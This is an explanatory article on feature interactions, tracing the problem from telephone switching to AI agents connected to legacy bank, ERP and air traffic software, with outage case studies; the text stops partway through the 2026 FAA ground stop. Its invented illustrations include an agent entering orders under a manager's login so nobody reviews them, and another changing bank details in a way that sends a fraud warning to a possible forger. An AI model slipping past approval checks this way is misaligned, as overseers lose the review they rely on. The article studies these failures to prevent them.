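# Emergent failures when AI agents are added to legacy institutional software

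## What is a feature interaction, and what is an AI agent on old software?

A feature interaction occurs when one feature of a software system changes or defeats the behaviour of another, though each works as intended alone. Telephone engineers named the problem in the 1980s, after they found that services such as call waiting and call forwarding could interfere with each other on the same line. Banks, hospitals, airlines and government offices depend on software that may be decades old, and some now connect it to AI agents, which are language models that look up records, change them and send messages in pursuit of a goal. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), described such agents as "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments". An agent and the old system beneath it may each work as intended, yet together pay the wrong account.

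### Features and the base beneath them

Pamela Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), which Zave wrote at AT&T, defines a feature as "an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose". A system that engineers describe by its features takes the form

B + F1 + F2 + F3 …

Here B is the base system, meaning the existing software, and each F is a feature added to it. The plus sign stands for whatever rules decide which feature acts first, which messages each one receives and what happens when two respond to the same event. The same features can behave differently under different rules.

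Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) note in *Feature interaction*, a review of the telephone research, that different developers usually write the features at different times and test each one in isolation. They also define feature interaction precisely enough for a machine to check. Suppose feature F1 is meant to satisfy requirement P1, and feature F2 is meant to satisfy requirement P2. The features interact if B + F1 satisfies P1 and B + F2 satisfies P2, but B + F1 + F2 does not satisfy both.

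A feature also differs from a service in that it can't work by itself. Call waiting needs a telephone service under it, while plain telephone service works alone. Braithwaite and Atlee (1994) build this distinction into their model of a call in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*.

### Two telephone calls

Nancy subscribes to call waiting and to call forwarding on busy, which sends her calls to an assistant when her line is in use. She is talking to Greg when John calls. Without either feature, the base system would give John a busy tone. With call waiting, John would hear ringing and Nancy would hear a short tone, and she could put Greg on hold to answer. With call forwarding, John's call would go to the assistant. The system cannot do both with the same call, so one of the two features will not work as Nancy expects.

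Braithwaite and Atlee's model stacks the features above the basic call, and messages travel down the stack. Each feature either passes a message on unchanged or consumes it and acts. Call waiting starts when it receives the notice that the line is busy, and it consumes that notice, so a forwarding feature lower in the stack that is triggered by the same notice never starts. If the two features are swapped, forwarding consumes the notice and call waiting never starts. Somebody has to choose the order, and that order determines which feature Nancy loses.

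The other standard example involves three people. A subscribes to originating call screening, which blocks outgoing calls to listed numbers, and has put C on the list. B forwards calls to C. Then A calls B:

1. A's screening feature compares the dialled number with its list. The list contains C and not B, so the call goes through, and the screening feature shuts down.
2. The call reaches B's line. B's forwarding feature opens a second call to C and joins the two.
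3. A is now connected to C, the one person the screening should have kept out of reach.

In Braithwaite and Atlee's trace, any number A is connected to must have passed the screening test, even after screening has finished. B's number passed, but C's was never tested. The conflict appears only after the screening feature has stopped running, and it involves two subscribers' features, which is why Calder and colleagues count such cases among the hardest to detect. Refusing to forward the call would preserve A's feature but break B's.

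Applying forwarding before screening, instead of after it, fixes one failure but causes another, as Bredereke (2002) shows in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*. Suppose parents have blocked certain numbers on the family line. If screening comes first, a teenager can forward the line to a blocked number, dial home, and get through. Applying forwarding first prevents this. But if a subscriber who has blocked long-distance calls then forwards the home line to a friend's house in the next town, every incoming call counts as a long-distance call from that line, and screening blocks it.

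No component in either example is faulty. Screening checked the number that A dialled and forwarding redirected the call, both as designed. Each feature would pass a test against its own specification. But nobody had written down whether "a call to C" means a call dialled to C or a call that ends at C, which were the same before forwarding existed. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), a paper on combining machine-learning models, finds the same pattern in cars and smart homes, where engineers build and test the parts separately and unexpected behaviour appears when they combine them.

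Many feature interactions are harmless, and designers intend some of them. Zimmer and Atlee (2012), in *Ordering Features by Category*, describe a caller-identification feature that looks up the incoming number in the subscriber's personal directory and displays a name instead of digits. Zave describes a system that gives every treatment of a busy line a priority and applies only the highest-priority one. A lower-priority treatment then does nothing, contrary to its description, but the designers intend this because it lets them add a new treatment without rewriting the old ones. Zave complains that most of the literature treats every interaction as bad.

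The same behaviour can be right for one subscriber and wrong for another. In another of Zave's examples, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk today, a call for Alice should reach Carol. If Alice has borrowed Bob's office while he is on holiday, the call should not reach Carol, who is Bob's secretary and has nothing to do with Alice. The forwarding settings are identical in both cases, but people chose them for different reasons.

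Interactions are also common. In *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, Griffeth (1996) examined the 28 possible pairs of eight everyday telephone features and found specified interactions in 20 of them, 37 in all. Engineers had already found these interactions and written rules for them, so the count measures how often features affect one another, not how often they do damage. Subscribers still had to learn what Griffeth calls "arbitrary rules" about which feature stops working when. Zimmer and Atlee later catalogued 352 features that a single telephone subscriber might use, which make 61,776 pairs, not counting groups of three.

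Features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control telephone switches. *About Feature Interaction*, Zave's guide to the research, dates recognition of the problem to the early 1980s, while Bredereke dates it to the end of that decade, when publications became more frequent. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network*, a Bell Labs abstract of January 1989, called fitting a new feature to the existing ones "a significant task" and proposed working through them one by one. That July, researchers at Bellcore, the regional American telephone companies' shared laboratory, presented "The Feature Interaction Problem in Telecommunications Systems" in London. The first international workshop met in St Petersburg, Florida, in December 1992, with contributions such as Muller, Magill and Smith's *The Application of Constraint Satisfaction to Feature Interactions* (1992),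 and further workshops followed at regular intervals.

### Old software and the rules outside it

A legacy system is old software that an institution still depends on, often poorly documented and costly to replace. A bank's ledger, for example, holds the balance of every account and records each payment as a debit and a credit. Many banks still close the day's accounts with an overnight run of mainframe-era programs. An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system handles purchasing, stock, invoices, payroll and accounts using shared data, and a company customizes it over the years with extra fields and approval rules. In air traffic control, each control centre's computers process flight plans and pass them to the next centre, whose software may come from a different supplier and date from a different decade.

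Zave's form fits all of these. The original ledger is B, and card payments, online banking and fraud checks are features that later teams added.

Some of the rules such an institution runs on were never written into its software. A purchasing clerk may know that an asterisk after a supplier's name means the supplier is in dispute and must not be paid yet, or that nobody changes payment details in the last two days of the month. The software would allow both the payment and the change. The work goes well because staff apply the missing rules themselves, and new staff learn them from experienced colleagues.

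Telephone researchers met a milder form of this problem. Calder and colleagues call operational systems "notoriously poorly documented", and Bredereke lists undocumented assumptions, which a new service can make false, among the main causes of interactions. They were writing about software, so applying the point to the habits of clerks and controllers is an inference. Zave's forwarding example gives it some support, because the right answer there depended on something that no switch recorded. Reiff-Marganiec (2002) found in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* that, even for software, nearly all existing approaches treated feature interaction in isolation and ignored evolving legacy systems.

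### The agent and its loop

An AI agent is a language model that, in the words of the software developer Simon Willison, "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that the model can choose to call, such as a database query, an email sender or an interface to a legacy system. The agent can act only through its tools, so one whose only tool reads invoices can misreport an invoice but cannot pay it.

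Most agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered it as a replacement for the separate connectors that developers wrote for each data source. A small program called an MCP server sits in front of the old system and publishes a list of tools with a description of each. The AI application fetches the list, the model picks a tool and fills in the details, and the server turns the request into something the old system accepts. The July 2026 release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) report close to half a billion downloads a month of the main developer kits.

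Those downloads are weak evidence about banks and ministries. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 public MCP tools and found that software development made up 90% of server downloads. Tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The data include some institutional systems, such as a server for the business suite Odoo and tools from Griffin Bank, but connections that an institution builds privately for its own ledger would not appear in public repositories.

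As an example of the loop, suppose a company's accounts department gives an agent a letter and tells it to update Harlow Paper's payment details because the supplier has moved to a new bank. The agent has one tool that searches the supplier records in the ERP system and another that edits them.

1. The application passes the model the instruction, the letter and the descriptions of the tools. The model responds with a request to search for "Harlow Paper".
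2. The MCP server runs the search and returns the record, with the old bank account and a contact address. The application adds this to the text in front of the model and runs the model again.
3. The model compares the record with the letter and requests an edit that enters the new account number. The letter also gives a new email address, so the edit includes that as well.
4. The ERP system accepts the edit and returns a confirmation. The application runs the model once more. Nothing remains to be done, the model reports that the task is complete, and the loop ends.

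Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe the same cycle in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. The model plans, decides whether to call a tool, and receives the result as input to the next round. No programmer wrote the four steps in advance.

Suppose the ERP system also has an older feature that sends a warning to a supplier's contact address whenever the supplier's bank details change, so that the supplier can object to a change it never requested. The agent replaced the account and the address in a single edit, so the warning goes to the new address. If the letter was forged, the forger receives the warning. Clerks had always avoided this problem by changing the account first and the address only after the supplier had replied, but no manual recorded this habit. The case is invented, but it resembles the screened call because in both, one feature relies on an address and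 another changes where that address leads.

A more careful agent might have telephoned the supplier first, but nothing in its instruction or its tools called for that. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves such checks to whoever builds the connection. Its July 2026 specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and the protocol lets a tool stop midway and ask the user to confirm. The specification also states that MCP cannot enforce its own principles of consent.

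In Zave's terms, the agent is another feature added to the base system. It adds functionality with a coherent purpose, arrives years after the base system and usually from another team, and, like call waiting, depends on that system to work. The one difference is that the model decides at run time how to combine the functions it can access. Doshi and colleagues are among the few to apply the telephone concept of feature interaction explicitly to agents, though they treat the agent's tools as the interacting features. In their example, a calendar agent can list events, update them and send email. When it moves a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment, each tool works as designed, but the agent's email to colleagues reveals what the appointment is for. Treating the whole agent as a new feature on a legacy system is an inference that goes beyond their paper.

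The step matters because people who build these systems sometimes assume the opposite. *Flowr* (2026), a design for running supermarket supply chains with agents, puts the stock-monitoring and supplier agents behind separate MCP servers, with a manager approving actions. According to the paper, this separation should let each workflow "evolve independently without disrupting the broader system". Telephone features were also separate modules, and Zave regards interaction as a by-product of that modularity. The two agents in *Flowr* still act on the same shelves and orders, even though their code is kept on separate servers.

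## What kinds of feature interaction are there?

The busy line, the screened call and Harlow Paper's redirected warning all fit the same definition, but a fix for one would do little for the others. For example, choosing which feature acts first fixes the busy line but not the screened call. Researchers have therefore sorted interactions into kinds, most often by cause. Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993) sorted them this way in *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* because "problems arising from the same cause may have the same solution". They worked at Bellcore and wrote for the builders of the intelligent network (the IN of the title), a design that let telephone companies add services from competing suppliers more quickly. Their collection of examples also served as a benchmark for testing proposed remedies.

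### Three causes

Cameron and colleagues named three causes of feature interaction: violated assumptions, limits on network support, and problems intrinsic to distributed systems, whose parts run on separate machines. Bredereke's *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?* lists the twelve narrower causes they placed under these headings.

An assumption fails when a designer takes something for granted about the rest of the system and a later feature makes it false. The assumption may concern names, the data a feature can obtain, which organisation runs which part, what controls a call, or the signals that pass between the parts. Screening assumed that the number dialled was the number reached. Automatic callback assumes that a busy line produces a busy signal. A caller who gets that signal can ask the switch to watch the other line and connect the two when it is free. But if the person called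 has call waiting, the switch offers the new call as a second call and never sends the busy signal. Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, show that the caller then cannot activate callback even though the line is busy.

One limit on network support is the telephone itself, which has twelve buttons and a hook. On one calling card, pressing # at the end of a call let the customer make another without entering the card number again. On one voice mail system, # marked the end of the mailbox number. A customer who used the card to call the mailbox and pressed # might have meant to finish the mailbox number or to make another call. Bell solved this by making the card feature respond only when the customer held # for at least two seconds.

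Other limits are inside the network. Bredereke gives the example of Domino's Pizza, whose customers all dial the same number while the network looks up the right shop for the caller's area. Originating call screening also needs a lookup, to fetch the list of blocked numbers. Some switches allow only one lookup per call, to prevent endless loops, so a household with screening can't call Domino's on those switches. Allowing a second lookup would help, but the problem would return if a third feature also needed one.

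The last group would exist even with generous equipment, because separate activities share things and overlap in time. Three-way calling and call waiting both need a bridge, the device that joins a second call to a line, and the switch in Au and Atlee's example gives each line only one. A subscriber who has accepted a second call through call waiting therefore cannot start a three-way call. Timing causes trouble too:

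1. A calls B, finds the line busy and activates callback.
2. B hangs up. The switch starts to connect A to B, as A asked.
3. At the same moment B uses automatic recall, which dials the last person who called. That person is A.
4. Each feature finds the other party's line busy. If A and B both try again, the same thing can happen again.

The three causes overlap more than the scheme suggests. The limited signals of a telephone explain the trouble with #, but Bredereke also traces it to a false assumption, since each service's designers assumed they had the buttons to themselves. Knowing a cause therefore does not always determine the fix, because the first explanation suggests adding signals, while the second suggests putting one group in charge of the whole user interface, as Bredereke recommends.

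The distinction proved more useful when the technology changed. Lennox and Schulzrinne, in *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*, point out that an internet telephone can state who should receive a transferred call, whereas an older one needed a sequence of tones and taps on the hook. This removes a whole class of limits, but features now run on machines that belong to separate organisations, some of them competitors with little reason to cooperate. When Kolberg and Magill checked the benchmark against Tina, a new telephone architecture, they found that forwarding loops and the clash between callback and recall were still possible. Bredereke attributes the interactions that remain to violated assumptions and conflicting goals.

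If old institutional software behaves the same way, a richer connection such as MCP should remove some of the interactions caused by limited screen space and missing fields, but not those caused by false assumptions. None of these studies tested this, so it remains an inference from telephony.

### How many users and how many components

Cameron and colleagues also sorted their 22 examples by who and what takes part. Au and Atlee set out the groups as follows.

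| Participants | Examples | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| One user, one component | 5 | Call waiting and three-way calling need the same bridge |
| One user, several components | 3 | Card calls and voice mail both use the # button |
| Several users, one component | 2 | A subscriber forwards the line to a blocked number, then dials home |
| Several users, several components | 8 | Callback and recall dial each other at the same moment |
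| Customer features and the company's own system features | 4 | Long-distance calling affects message-rate billing |

The second axis matters because it reflects how much of the system an engineer must examine at once. Au and Atlee ran the benchmark through a tool that combines models of individual features and searches the result for conflicts. They counted 23 interactions because one example contains two. The tool found all six interactions that involve one user and one component, but only five of the other seventeen.

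Part of that gap came from the tool's scope. Au and Atlee had designed it for customer features on the switch, and seven of the misses involved services or features that they could not describe in its notation. Another four needed a check they had not finished building. The last was the race between callback and recall, which they could not detect because their models did not record durations. The size of the models was also an obstacle. The combined model of a group of calls had about 200 transitions between states with three-way calling alone and about 1,000 with call waiting alone. With one feature on each of two users' lines, it had more than 5,000.

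### Conflicts on paper and conflicts in the machine

Features can also interact simply because two people want opposite things. This is not one of the twelve narrower causes, but Zave includes conflicting goals in a list of common causes. In Bredereke's example, one subscriber pays for an unlisted number, and another pays for a display that shows who is calling and would reveal the unlisted number. Better equipment would not help. The company can only weaken one of the two features, for example by displaying a row of ones in place of the number.

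*The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems* (Keck and Kuehn, 1998), a survey of ten years' research, allows for such cases. Its "emergence level view" sorts interactions by the level at which they arise, from conflicts between requirements (statements of what each feature should do) to competition for resources in the working system. Keck and Kuehn used this view to explain why no single approach could handle the whole problem.

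Anyone who compares the descriptions of the unlisted number and caller display can see that they conflict before any code exists. The descriptions of call waiting and three-way calling don't reveal their conflict. To find it, an engineer has to know how many bridges the switch gives each line, and a second bridge would remove it. Counting bridges would not reveal the first conflict, and neither method would find the callback race, which depends on when two people act. In *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993) reviewed the methods for avoiding, detecting and resolving interactions and judged them "all partial solutions".

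Bredereke partly disagrees with this. Bredereke argues that if the requirements described a system's behaviour completely, they would already contain every interaction, at least implicitly, and that engineers should tackle interactions there. That may be true, but the requirements would have to state the number of bridges and the timing of every step, and the operators of old systems rarely have documents nearly that detailed. Bredereke also regards feature interaction as a collection of separate problems from different domains, so the practical disagreement with Keck and Kuehn is small.

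### A taxonomy for any software

"Call control" means little to someone who maintains a payroll system or a lift. Shehata, Eberlein and Fapojuwo (2007), in *A taxonomy for identifying requirement interactions in software systems*, object that Cameron's categories are too specific to telephony, and offer a general scheme. They describe any system through three kinds of element:

- axioms, which are properties that must always hold;
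- dynamic requirements, which state what the system does when a certain event occurs in a certain state;
- resources, such as the infrared sensors in a burglar alarm.

Pairing these elements gives 6 main categories, such as clashes between an axiom and a resource or between two dynamic requirements. The categories divide into 17 subcategories by which attributes of the two elements clash, and into 29 types by why they clash. Each type has a scenario with a guideline for detecting it.

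A dynamic requirement has four main attributes: a starting state, a trigger, an action and a next state. Call waiting and call forwarding on busy have the same starting state, a busy line, and the same trigger, a second incoming call. Their next states differ, because with call waiting the subscriber hears a tone, while with call forwarding the call rings at an assistant's desk. Shehata and colleagues call this type of interaction non-determinism, and it applies only when the starting states and triggers match. An engineer can therefore list every pair of requirements with the same starting state and trigger and compare their next states, without first guessing which features might conflict.

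Harlow Paper's warning would fall under Shehata and colleagues' "order" type, because the outcome depends on whether the account or the address changes first. A check for this type could flag the pair but would not show which order is safe. Shehata and colleagues left methods of resolving interactions out of their taxonomy, reasoning that resolution depends heavily on the preferences of the people involved and the kind of software.

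The figure of 29 includes "override", where one action cancels another, twice, once for requirements with the same trigger and once for requirements whose triggers follow one another. Separating the two cases helps people search for conflicts, but they are the same phenomenon. The method also works only on requirements written down in enough detail to compare.

A longer list of types doesn't show which are most common. In *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues complain that researchers know too little about the kinds of interaction in real systems, despite years of work on detecting and resolving them.

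### Counting the failures of agents

Research on agents has the opposite strength because it built its categories from records of failure. The best-known taxonomy is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They studied systems in which several language-model agents share a task, with one writing a program, for instance, and another testing it. From 1,642 recorded runs across seven software frameworks, they sorted the failures into 14 modes under three headings. Faults in the system's design account for about 44% of failures, misalignment between agents for 32%, and poor checking of the results for 24%. The modes include disobeying the task specification, repeating a step and ignoring another agent's input. The runs used older models, so the shares may well have changed since, and Cemri and colleagues do not claim that their list is exhaustive.

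For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed developer reports from the public issue pages of 21 projects. They used a language model to select 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent systems, and manual review left 944. They sorted these into 17 categories of issue, then identified 540 causes in 14 categories and 427 solutions in 10.

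| Most frequent issues | Share of 944 | Most frequent causes | Share of 540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and execution | 22.0% | Workflow | 29.4% |
| Memory and state | 14.7% | Tool integration | 11.7% |
| Feature requests | 13.2% | Memory | 11.1% |
| Implementation | 10.6% | Integration | 10.4% |
| Tools | 9.2% | Agent lifecycle (creating and running agents) | 10.4% |

These are shares of what developers chose to report, including requests for new features, which aren't failures. Only three reports (0.3%) concern security, which is poor evidence that security problems are rare. Of 128 unsolved issues, 27 involved trouble reproducing the problem.

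Several of the reports resemble problems known from telephone systems, though this comparison is an inference that Rehman and colleagues don't make. In one, a group of agents kept timing out because another session had locked the tools they needed, which is contention for a resource. In another, events from agents running in parallel arrived interleaved. In a third, a model provider's interface rejected a conversation among several agents because it required messages to alternate between a user and an assistant. Zave's list of causes includes this one, in which designers take a protocol made for two parties and later use it for more.

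Many other agent failures do not fit the telephone taxonomies. An agent that disobeys its instructions or approves a wrong answer has failed on its own. MAST covers both failures of a single part and failures that arise from combining parts. This is sensible for someone running agents, because both kinds do damage, but MAST's percentages therefore do not measure how common feature interactions are. The telephone taxonomies also have no category for a component that gives different results on the same input, which Rehman and colleagues record under output inconsistency.

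The telephone researchers paid more attention to ownership. The features they studied belonged to different subscribers and suppliers, and one of Cameron's narrower causes is a false assumption about who runs which part of the network (its administrative domains). *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST comes from systems whose agents share a coordinating program and a workspace. The paper classifies failures among agents that serve separate parties and keep their own private records. In that setting, some MAST modes disappear, such as the loss of a shared conversation history; others become more acute, such as failing to ask for clarification; and new ones appear, such as failing to discover a useful capability. An institution that connects its agent to a supplier's agent is closer to this case than to the one MAST describes.

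None of the three agent taxonomies has a separate category for an old base system with decades of customization. The projects that Rehman and colleagues studied are mostly toolkits for building agents, so their counts are weak evidence about a bank's ledger. The counts also don't test Cameron's hope that a shared cause means a shared solution, because Rehman and colleagues match issues with causes and with solutions but don't match causes with solutions.

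Cameron's three causes apply fairly easily to agents added to old software. The agent examples in the table below are invented for illustration. In each one, the agent and the old system both work as intended on their own.

| Cause | Telephone example | Illustration with an agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Violated assumption | Screening assumes that the number dialled is the number reached | A purchasing system treats any order entered under a manager's login as approved. An agent uses a manager's login, so nobody reviews the orders it enters. |
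| Limit of support | Card calls and voice mail both need the # button | An old patient record has one short notes field. The laboratory's software reads an initial "R" as "repeat the test", and an agent begins its notes with "R" for "reviewed". |
| Problem intrinsic to distributed systems | Callback and recall dial each other at the same moment | Two agents each see £500 left in a budget, and each approves a £400 purchase before the other's purchase reaches the ledger. |

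## What did outages in telephone and air traffic networks show?

When call waiting blocks call forwarding, one subscriber loses one call, but networks that run on the same kind of software have also failed across whole regions. Investigators have traced a few of these failures step by step. AT&T's long-distance network failed in January 1990, several local telephone networks failed in June and July 1991, and a fault in an air traffic network stopped departures across the United States on 13 November 2026. In each case, messages between components caused most of the disruption. Only the 2026 failure comes close to meeting the strict definition of a feature interaction.

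### AT&T, 15 January 1990

In 1990 AT&T carried more than 70% of American long-distance traffic through 114 large computerized switches, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995). The switches exchanged messages about calls over a separate signalling network. Each switch kept a map of which others were in service. It also had two signalling processors, so one could take over if the other failed.

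In mid-December 1989 AT&T loaded new software into all 114 switches. Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, explained one of the changes to the trade magazine *Telephony*, and Neumann (1990) circulated the passage as *Cause of AT&T network failure*. Under the old software, a switch that had recovered from a fault sent a message to signal that it was back, and the switches connected to it double-checked. Under the new software, it started sending calls without that message, and the first call attempt was the signal. This was quicker, but the other switches were now updating their maps just as the calls started to arrive.

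AT&T's official report, which Kemp (1990) posted online as *AT&T Crash Statement*, describes most of the chain of events that followed. The last step comes from Seese.

1. At about 2:30 p.m. on Monday 15 January, a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem and started its normal recovery routine, which takes four to six seconds. It sent messages asking the connected switches for no new calls, and they marked it as out of service.
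2. The New York switch recovered and sent out call attempts. When the first one reached a connected switch, the signalling processor there began to update its map.
3. A software flaw left that processor vulnerable for several seconds. Two call attempts from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other and damaged some of its data, so the switch took the processor out of service to restart it.
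4. The second processor took over. Another closely spaced pair of messages disabled that one too, which cut the switch off from the signalling network.
5. This switch now sent out its own request for no new calls, restarted, and began sending call attempts. Those calls disabled further switches in the same way.

The flaw, which Burke reconstructs in outline, was one misplaced instruction in a program written in the language C. When a call attempt arrived from a switch marked as out of service, the program checked whether a buffer, a temporary store for messages, was empty. If it was, the program recorded that the other switch was back. If it wasn't, because the processor was still dealing with the previous message, the program reached the command "break". It should have left this check and gone on to process the new message, but in C a "break" inside an "if" check ends the larger block of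 code around it. The program therefore skipped the step that finds where the message's data belongs, went on to the next step, and overwrote data it still needed. Error-correction software detected the damage and shut the processor down.

The problem in New York lasted seconds, but the network stayed unstable for nine hours because each switch that recovered sent out the calls that disabled others. The outage resembles what engineers now call a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. Heavy demand did not start it, since AT&T reported that people made fewer calls that day than on a normal Monday.

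Sims (1990) reported in *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* that about half the calls dialled on AT&T's network failed. Burke puts the number of blocked calls at more than 50 million and AT&T's own loss at more than $60 million. The 50 million probably includes many repeat attempts, since by Burke's account the network normally carried about 115 million calls a day.

AT&T's December update was mainly meant to let switches reach the backup signalling network faster. AT&T had tested it rigorously in its laboratories, and it had then run on every switch for a month, through the Christmas rush, without trouble. When the outage began, the engineers tried their standard procedures, which had always worked before, but all of them failed. They stabilized the network by suspending signalling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the vulnerable processors,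 and cleared the last link at 11:30 p.m.

On Tuesday AT&T went back to the previous software. Its engineers then found the suspicious code, reproduced the failure in the laboratory and corrected the code. A hacker had told reporters about being inside the New York switch at the time of the failure, but Neumann noted that AT&T could reproduce the failure on its test equipment, so a break-in isn't needed to explain it.

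### The local outages of June and July 1991

Local telephone companies were adopting the same kind of signalling, known as Signaling System 7. The Los Angeles Times article *Phone Outages Show Hazards of New Technology* explained that a local office holds each call for an instant while it sends a message ahead to check whether the other line is free. Those messages also carry the caller's number, so new features such as caller identification and selective call forwarding were coming to depend on the signalling network.

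Then it began to fail. Deseret News' *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991) lists the main outages:

| Date | Area | Customers | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Washington, D.C., Maryland, Virginia and West Virginia | 5 million | 8 hours |
| 26 June | Los Angeles | 3 million | 3 hours |
| 1 July | Pittsburgh | 1 million | 6 hours |
| 1 July | San Francisco | 2.4 million | 4 minutes |
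| 2 July | Pittsburgh | the same 1 million | 3 hours |

The total of more than 12 million customers includes the people of Pittsburgh twice. All of these networks relayed signalling messages through computers called signal transfer points, which came from DSC Communications of Plano, Texas.

Frank Perpiglia, a DSC vice president, explained the cause to a House subcommittee on 9 July, according to a *Washington Post* article that Zubairi reprinted in *To Test or Not to Test the Software*. One customer had asked for a change to the basic software of the signal transfer points, and DSC made the change and sent it to five of the seven regional telephone companies. Three binary digits in the new code were wrong. DSC normally tested new software for four months before release, but it skipped those tests this time because, in Perpiglia's words, "the change was small".

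DSC and Bellcore later traced the error to a patch (a small correction to existing software), in which a programmer had typed 6 instead of D in a 23-character line. This fits the testimony if the characters were hexadecimal digits, because 6 is 0110 and D is 1101, which differ in three places. The accounts disagree on dates. Perpiglia testified that DSC distributed the change between December 1990 and April 1991, but the later report described a patch to an update that DSC had field-tested in June. The earlier dates fit better with a first outage in Los Angeles on 10 June, which federal investigators included in the same series.

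The wrong digits caused trouble only when another fault occurred. DSC's computers could normally route calls around a minor fault, such as the failure of a single circuit board. The faulty code made them respond instead with a flood of erroneous messages, which crowded out the messages that set up calls. In Los Angeles on 26 June, one downtown unit sent a burst of false information about problems in the network and then shut itself down. Other units acted on the false information. Callers who could not get through kept redialling, which added more traffic.

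Finding the error took more than a week. DSC sent about half a dozen engineers to each affected area, while 200 others searched at its headquarters. On 4 July they narrowed the problem to 200 lines of software, which they read by eye, and found the error the next day. The telephone companies installed a patch.

The phone companies might have avoided some of the outages by sharing information. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that key operations staff at Bell Atlantic, which served Washington and Pittsburgh, apparently knew nothing of Pacific Bell's failure on 10 June, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Outages Linked to Phone Firms' Failure to Share Information*. The FCC proposed rules requiring the companies to notify one another, and wider industry reforms followed.

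### How often software was to blame

Outages on this scale are too rare to show what usually breaks a telephone network. In *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network*, Kuhn (1997) looked for the usual causes in the reports that American companies had to file with the FCC about outages affecting more than 30,000 customers. The study covers the first two years of these reports, from April 1992 to March 1994. Kuhn measured each outage in customer-minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the duration in minutes, so a 20-minute outage that affects 10,000 customers counts as 200,000.

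| Cause | Outages | Share of outages | Share of customer-minutes | Average duration (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by company staff | 77 | 25% | 14% | 149 |
| Errors by other people, mostly cut cables | 73 | 24% | 14% | 360 |
| Hardware failures | 56 | 19% | 7% | 160 |
| Software failures | 44 | 14% | 2% | 119 |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 11% | 18% | 828 |
| Overloads | 18 | 6% | 44% | 1,124 |
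| Vandalism | 3 | 1% | 1% | 456 |

Kuhn acknowledges that the share attributed to overloads is too high because the reports counted every customer of an overloaded facility, including those whose calls went through. The small share attributed to software surprised Kuhn because a single switch might run several million lines of code.

Kuhn attributes this mainly to how quickly companies recovered. About half the software in a telephone switch existed to detect and correct errors. Operators watched the switches around the clock and could usually change the software while it ran, and manufacturers could repair a switch from thousands of miles away. A restart often fixed the problem, at least temporarily. The network could also route calls around a failed switch. Kuhn calls such a system loosely coupled, a term from Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* that means its parts have some slack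 in timing and in the order of operations. This slack required the switches to exchange information about their condition, which made their interactions more complex. Kuhn thinks the tradeoff was good overall, but names the 1990 AT&T outage as the most spectacular failure to result from it.

The figure of 2% also depends on what counts as a software failure. Kuhn counted only errors in the code, and classed mismatched software versions and mistakes during upgrades as errors by company staff. Together, those two categories accounted for about three times as many customer-minutes as errors in the code did. An estimate of the risk of changing a working system should include them.

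Of the 44 software failures, 31 happened while the software was recovering from another problem. The faults of 1990 and 1991 fit this pattern, since both involved code that dealt with trouble elsewhere in the network. Such code runs less often than the code that connects ordinary calls, which probably helps its errors go unnoticed.

Kuhn's two years began after the worst software outages had passed. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, had asked the large telephone companies about outages in 1990 and 1991 and published the results in *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993). The companies reported 1,006 outages that lasted at least 15 minutes and affected at least 10,000 customers each. Software problems caused 198 of these outages but accounted for 37.0 million of the 69.3 million customers affected. A single outage in 1990, presumably AT&T's, accounted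 for 21.7 million. The 44 software failures in Kuhn's study affected about 5.2 million customers in total. GAO counted customers rather than customer-minutes, so its measure is not quite the same as Kuhn's. Still, the contrast suggests that software's share of the damage depends heavily on whether the period includes one very large failure.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

Air traffic control has long depended on telephone lines. In the autumn of 1991, another AT&T failure in New York cut many of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) radar, radio and computer links. GAO reported that 1,174 flights were cancelled or delayed as a result. The FAA expected a new leased network to prevent a repeat.

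By 2026 the contractor L3Harris owned and maintained the FAA's telecommunications network and had replaced more than 70% of the copper wire due for conversion to fibre. The work required new Juniper routers that translate between the older and newer parts of the network. On 13 November an L3Harris technician installed one at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. ABC News reported in *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) that the router began sending out thousands of connection attempts soon after the technician switched it on. A similar router that had been in service in Texas for a few weeks also malfunctioned.

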